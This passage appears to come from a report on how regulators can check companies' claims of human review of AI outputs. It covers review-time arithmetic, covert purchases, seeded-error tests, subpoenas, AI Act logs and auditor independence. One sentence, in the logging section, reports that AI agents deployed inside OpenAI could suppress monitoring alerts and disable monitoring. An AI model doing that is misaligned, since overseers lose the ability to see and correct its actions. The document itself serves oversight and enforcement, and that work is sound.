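The company would probably dispute the 90 seconds. The regulator could instead use the company's own figure, if a training manual or a contractor's quota gives one, or a time that few readers could beat. A 60-word answer takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, without checking it. Even at 15 seconds per answer, the company would need about 130 reviewers a day, more than twice as many as it has.

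The arithmetic can disprove a claim of human oversight, but reviewers who had enough time may still not have read anything. The arithmetic can also expose hidden human work. The SEC found that Presto hired, trained and supervised its order takers abroad, and what that cost would have been hard to reconcile with the claim that its product eliminated "human order taking".

Journalists and competitors can do the same calculation if a company publishes its volume and the size of its review team, but only a court or an authority with compulsory powers can require the company to disclose its payroll.

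### Buying the product

A regulator can also buy the product under an assumed name. If a service promises that a lawyer reads every contract but returns a 40-page contract in two minutes, no lawyer has read it.

Planted errors are harder to use from outside the company, because the investigator controls the contract but not the software's output. The investigator needs contracts on which the software reliably makes mistakes, and might find them by testing a cheaper version of the product without lawyer review. Suppose the regulator then orders reviews of ten such contracts, the software makes an obvious mistake in each, and five of the mistakes come back uncorrected. If the lawyers caught nine in ten obvious mistakes, they would miss five or more in only about one in 600 such tests. Reviews that come back without mistakes are less informative, because the software may have got those contracts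 right.

A regulator can test a product on public sale by buying it as any customer would. EU law expressly lets the authorities that enforce the AI Act buy samples under a cover identity, and consumer authorities have a similar power in cross-border cases. But an official cannot easily pose as a hospital, so testing the summary program would require a willing customer and a way to keep false summaries out of real patients' records. Companies may also recognise a test. The SEC alleges that Nate prioritised orders from potential investors, so it makes sense to spread test orders over ordinary accounts and several weeks.

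### Asking the people who do the work

Reviewers know things that a log may not record, such as what happens to someone who rejects too many outputs. An interviewer will learn more from factual questions than from asking whether the checks are careful, because reviewers in experiments were poor judges of that. Useful questions include how many outputs they must review in an hour, what they can see besides the AI's output, and when they last rejected one. A few interviews may be unrepresentative. People who fear for their jobs may also give the answers their employer wants, though former employees are often freer to talk.

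Some employees come forward without being asked. EU law protects people who report breaches of consumer law or the AI Act from retaliation. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful case if the penalties exceed $1 million. The FTC Act offers no such reward, so someone who knows that a company has no human reviewers has more financial reason to report a lie to investors than the same lie to customers. Whistleblowers may see only one team or hold a grudge, so a regulator would want documents to confirm what they report.

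Internal messages are particularly useful because people wrote them at the time and usually did not expect a regulator to read them. In January 2022 a Presto executive wrote that the company would move to its own technology only "when we've nailed the HITL", meaning the humans in the loop. The company was therefore planning around human workers months before it told investors that its own technology eliminated human order taking. Messages can mislead, since people exaggerate when annoyed, so a regulator should check them against operating records. A regulator will normally need compulsory powers to obtain the messages.

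### Compulsory demands in the United States

The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand. It works like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony before the agency files a case. The recipient can ask the FTC to narrow the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the agency must ask a federal court to enforce it.

In October 2026 the FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify. These details come from one unnamed source. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also reported the demands. Asking about both safeguards and marketing makes sense because a deception case depends on whether the marketing misdescribes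 the safeguards.

States can make similar demands. The Miami Herald carried a report, also from an unnamed source, that New York's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of several states, seeking material on advertising and internal policies among much else. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is public, and it shows how such a demand can reach human oversight. Alabama issued it under its deceptive trade practices law after the attack on Hugging Face. Among its 16 requests, OpenAI had to:

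- describe the safety measures for the tests that led to the attack, and produce the documents about them
- identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing
- produce material on oversight of its model evaluations, including concerns that oversight was lacking

The request about employees' concerns could lead the state to witnesses who never came forward. The instructions, which are just as useful, required OpenAI to supply every earlier version of a document. In another case, those versions might show when a company changed "review every summary" to "review 2%". For any document that no longer existed, OpenAI had to state who had destroyed it, when, how and why. The person who compiled the response also had to sign an affidavit.

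Asking for "all documents" about safety has a cost, since it can produce more paper than a small office can read and give the company a reasonable ground to object. For an ordinary claim of human review, a regulator could start with a much shorter demand:

1. every version of the claim, with the dates it was in use
2. the number of outputs delivered each week
3. the reviewers' hours, quotas, pay terms and employers
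4. the review logs
5. every test of the reviewers, including the disappointing ones
6. messages in which staff discussed whether the claim was true

A regulator should also ask where each published percentage came from. The SEC found that some of Presto's automation rates came from its supplier, Hi Auto, and that Presto had not independently verified them.

The SEC's staff can issue subpoenas once the agency authorises a formal investigation, but the SEC, like the FTC, needs a court to enforce them. Private plaintiffs have no investigative powers before they sue and must wait for discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence. In the UnitedHealth case, the main discovery order came 28 months after the suit began. But it covered staff incentives and performance evaluations, as ArentFox Schiff notes, and these can reveal pressure on reviewers that a log of approvals would not show.

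Companies often object that such demands would expose trade secrets, but a regulator can usually check human review without the most sensitive ones, such as the source code that the court let UnitedHealth withhold.

Patients' privacy is harder to protect. An inspector can count reviews using codes instead of names, but checking whether a nurse missed an allergy requires reading the medical record, which may identify the patient even without a name. A regulator could have a clinician who is bound by confidentiality read a small sample of records on the vendor's premises.

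### The dispute over OpenAI's subpoena responses

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and sued less than seven weeks later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a far wider investigation, covering incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models.

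According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with some publicly available information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". By the state's account, OpenAI produced none of the internal messages or monitoring records that would show who was watching the tests.

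OpenAI disagrees that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He mentioned detailed technical reports, independent reports and a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

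Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold what an investigator asked for. Seven weeks is a short time to answer a broad subpoena, and large companies commonly hand over documents in stages. OpenAI may have had sound reasons for some redactions, since a precise account of how an agent broke into a computer could help someone repeat it. No court has ruled on whether its responses were adequate.

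A full list of incidents matters because the publicly disclosed ones may not be representative. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. The difference doesn't prove concealment, because the two counts may use different dates or definitions. But suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's staff were the first to notice 20 of the 27 disclosed incidents and only 5 of another 53. Someone who saw only the disclosed incidents would calculate that staff were first to notice 74% of them, while the rate for all 80 would be 31%.

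California could have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas. It sued instead, which gave it access to discovery, where a judge can decide disputes about particular documents. A list of everything withheld or redacted, with the reason for each, would make those disputes easier to decide. Alabama's subpoena requires such a list where OpenAI claims legal privilege. An EU consumer authority facing a similar refusal over an advertising claim could rely on Article 12 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

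### Logs and inspections under the AI Act

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires companies to create and keep some of the evidence before anyone suspects a problem.

| Article | What it requires | What it offers someone checking human review |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | When the system ran and what it did, but for most systems not necessarily who reviewed the output |
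| 18 | The provider keeps technical and quality-management documents for 10 years after the system goes on the market | The oversight that the provider designed |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for an appropriate period, at least six months | Recent use of the system |
| 21 | The provider gives an authority documents and any logs it controls, on a reasoned request | Access without going to court first |
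| 74 | Authorities get full access to documentation and development data where they need it, and to source code if other checks prove insufficient | A way to test whether the oversight controls work as described |

Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification. A hiring program could comply with logs that record every score without identifying any recruiter who checked them.

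Retention periods can also limit the evidence available. An authority investigating an advertisement from two years ago can still obtain the documents describing how people were supposed to oversee the system, but the company may have lawfully deleted the logs of the system's use. A company that makes claims about human review would be wise to keep its review logs for as long as someone could challenge those claims.

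Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control, so the vendor of a hiring program may hold the scores while the employer holds the record of what recruiters did with them. A regulator would need to match the two sets of records. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight that may belong to different people or organisations: correcting individual outputs in real time, monitoring the system's overall performance, and enforcing legal or contractual duties. A company could produce excellent records from its compliance officers even if nobody was correcting individual outputs, so an inspector should ask which layer the advertisement promised.

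Even a complete log shows only what a reviewer clicked, not whether they paid attention, and capable AI agents may interfere with the log. According to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI's report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Logs of such agents are better evidence if the company stores them where the agents can't change them.

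EU authorities can inspect without notice, which helps when reviewers behave differently if they know they are being watched. They can also compare how reviewers work during an inspection with how they work in an ordinary period. If nurses spend 95 seconds on each summary while the inspector is there but spent 12 seconds in the month before, the advertisement should be judged against the 12-second figure.

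These record-keeping duties start with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Audits and certificates

A regulator without the staff to inspect a company repeatedly can make the company pay an outsider to do it. The FTC has long required this in privacy and data security settlements, often every two years. These audits can fall short. Under the FTC's 2012 settlement with Facebook, the accounting firm PwC reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. Facebook learned during that period that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data, but the public did not learn the scale until 2018. The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook gave the agency the power to approve the assessor and barred the assessor from relying primarily on assertions by Facebook's management.

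The AI settlements have been milder, and neither Workado nor Pieces had to undergo outside testing. An order about human oversight could require the auditor to choose the outputs, plant errors in them and report the detection rate directly to the agency.

Companies can also voluntarily seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and the correction of problems. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

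A certificate is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for human review and that the company follows its own procedures. But the standard sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. If a vendor's procedure is to read 2% of summaries, each a week late, and the vendor follows it reliably, the auditor may find nothing wrong. The certificate would be accurate, but an advertisement that used it to suggest that clinicians catch dangerous mistakes would be misleading. An auditor could fill this gap by adding a seeded-error test to the certification.

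The draft European standard on human oversight may also help because it covers testing for automation bias, but no company can truthfully advertise that it meets the standard until it is final.

Auditors are less likely to report bad results when the company they audit chooses and pays them. New York City's hiring law excludes auditors who helped to develop or use the software, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor can still pick the auditor and pay the fee. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a stronger arrangement for pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors whom the factories chose and paid often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Other auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked some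 of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The incentive is much the same in audits of AI vendors, and a trade association or a regulator could run such a fund for audits of human review.

### A proposal for rechecking claims

No law sets a general interval for rechecking a claim of human oversight. The following schedule is a proposal for companies whose products could cause serious harm.

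| Claim | Routine check | Recheck immediately if |
|---|---|---|
| "A person reviews every output" | Every month, compare outputs, reviewers' hours and logs | Outputs per reviewer rise by more than a tenth |
| "Experts review our outputs" | Every six months, check the licences of the people named in the logs | The company changes its review contractor |
| "Human oversight makes it safer" | Every six months, run a seeded-error test; once a year, have an outsider run it | The AI model, the review screen or the method of choosing outputs changes |
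| "Fully automated" | Every three months, count all human interventions, including contractors' | The company hires people to handle difficult cases |

The check is monthly because a company can make its own claim false just by growing. If the number of answers rises by 10% a month and the review team stays the same size, the time available to review each answer falls from 90 seconds to 51 after six months and 29 after a year. The six-month interval for tests also fits the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs, so a surprising result can still be traced.

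Some vendors change their AI models every few weeks, so a full test after each change would be impractical. They could instead put a few deliberate errors in the review queue every week and run a full test only when reviewers catch fewer of them or a change to the model is large. For a recipe app whose cooks try out a few dishes, checking the records once a year is enough.

A company can also date its claim to limit what it has to keep proving. The statement "In October 2026, nurses read 25% of our summaries before delivery" remains true after the review team shrinks. But if the company leaves it on the website for two years, it may still mislead people about how many summaries nurses read now.
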